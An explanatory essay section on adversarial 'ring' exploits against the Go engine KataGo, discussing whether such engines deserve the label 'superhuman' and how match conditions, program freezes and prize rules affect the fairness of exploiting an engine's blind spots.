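The ring attack started a different argument about whether an engine that a strong amateur can beat deserves to be called superhuman. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that it doesn't. The post originally described Go as "unsolved", but its author chose the present title after commenters objected that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out perfect play, which nobody has done for Go.

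The argument that exploiting a blind spot is legitimate play is that a superhuman player should beat every human, and some humans beat these engines regularly. They win complete games that start from an empty board, with positions that the engine helped to create.

One commenter called this misleading because a program, rather than a person, had found the method. The program had used a substantial fraction of the computing that produced KataGo. Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had exploited the weakness before, although players had used KataGo since 2019. KataGo therefore probably beat everyone who played it seriously before the attack became public. But once people learned the method, they could win without a computer, so the claim that no human can beat the engine is false regardless of how the method was found.

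The researchers also found the word "superhuman" awkward. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, says they now use "typically superhuman". This is close to Wu's distinction between average and worst cases.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. If a fraction q of an engine's opponents know an exploit, its overall win rate is

$$W = (1-q)\,p_0 + q\,p_1$$

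where p₀ is its win rate against people who don't know the exploit and p₁ its win rate against those who do. Suppose these are 100 percent and 10 percent. If one opponent in 10,000 knows the exploit, the engine wins 99.99 percent of its games. If half of them know it, the engine wins 55 percent. Its play is the same in both cases, so "superhuman on average" depends on who turns up. A large prize would attract more people who know the trick.

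Morse told Lantz that KataGo was "100% superhuman" and that he thinks it is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He would be surprised if a perfect player gained even as much as White's normal 7.5-point bonus over a game. But he added the condition that the perfect player does not know what KataGo will get wrong.

The dispute is about that condition. In most of the sample games that FAR AI lists against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won by more than 100 points, although beginners can beat the adversary. Morse was talking about KataGo in 2026, and those games used a network from 2022, so the numbers don't contradict each other. They also measure different things. A perfect player who assumes perfect replies has no reason to try for a ring, and may never discover that KataGo misjudges rings.

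It is useful to call KataGo "superhuman" if the word comes with conditions. KataGo was superhuman against people who tried to play good Go, but the 2022 network was not superhuman against a strong amateur who knew about rings. Using the word without conditions suggests that KataGo understands every position at least as well as a person does, which the ring games disprove, but dropping it altogether would put KataGo in the same class as engines that professionals used to beat in normal games.

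### How match conditions affect the answer

An exploit that is fair in one match may be unfair or uninformative in another, depending largely on what each side could learn about the other in advance. Pelrine had studied records of games against KataGo, while KataGo had no information about Pelrine. This imbalance is easier to accept than it would be between two people, because anyone may download KataGo and its creator wants people to find its errors. Lee Sedol had no copy of AlphaGo, so if he had found a repeatable weakness during their match, most people would have admired him for it.

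A frozen program gives the human a stable target, and an author who agrees to the freeze accepts that risk. AWAKE's author therefore has a stronger complaint against the freeze than against Akutsu, who had received the program to look for weaknesses. Freezing also limits what a series of wins can prove. If a person wins ten games with the same trick against a program that can't learn, the tenth win confirms that the trick is reliable but reveals no new weakness.

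Repairs between games make the contest more even, provided both sides can adapt. Libratus and the poker professionals both adjusted overnight, so the preparation was fair to both sides. The conditions of Kasparov's 1997 match are harder to defend because he had no recent Deep Blue games to study.

Organisers can prevent some disputes by stating the rules precisely. They could have settled the passing dispute beforehand by requiring players to continue until they had captured any disputed stones, or by announcing that the computer's score was final and letting the developer test the engine under that rule. Such a test matters because a rule that blocks one exploit can introduce another, as the seki problem shows. It is harder to write rules about known traps. A rule telling players to "play real Go" would leave the referee to decide which of Pelrine's moves qualified.

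The purpose of the match and the prize matter too. Shin was playing for a large cash prize and a car. Morse thinks the sponsors may be trying to find out exactly how strong AI is compared to humans. If Shin had won by capturing a ring, they would have learned that KataGo still had the weakness, but not whether two stones was the right handicap for the best human player. The amateur who trapped AWAKE's bishop had entered an event that offered money for beating the program, so he had no reason to make winning harder.
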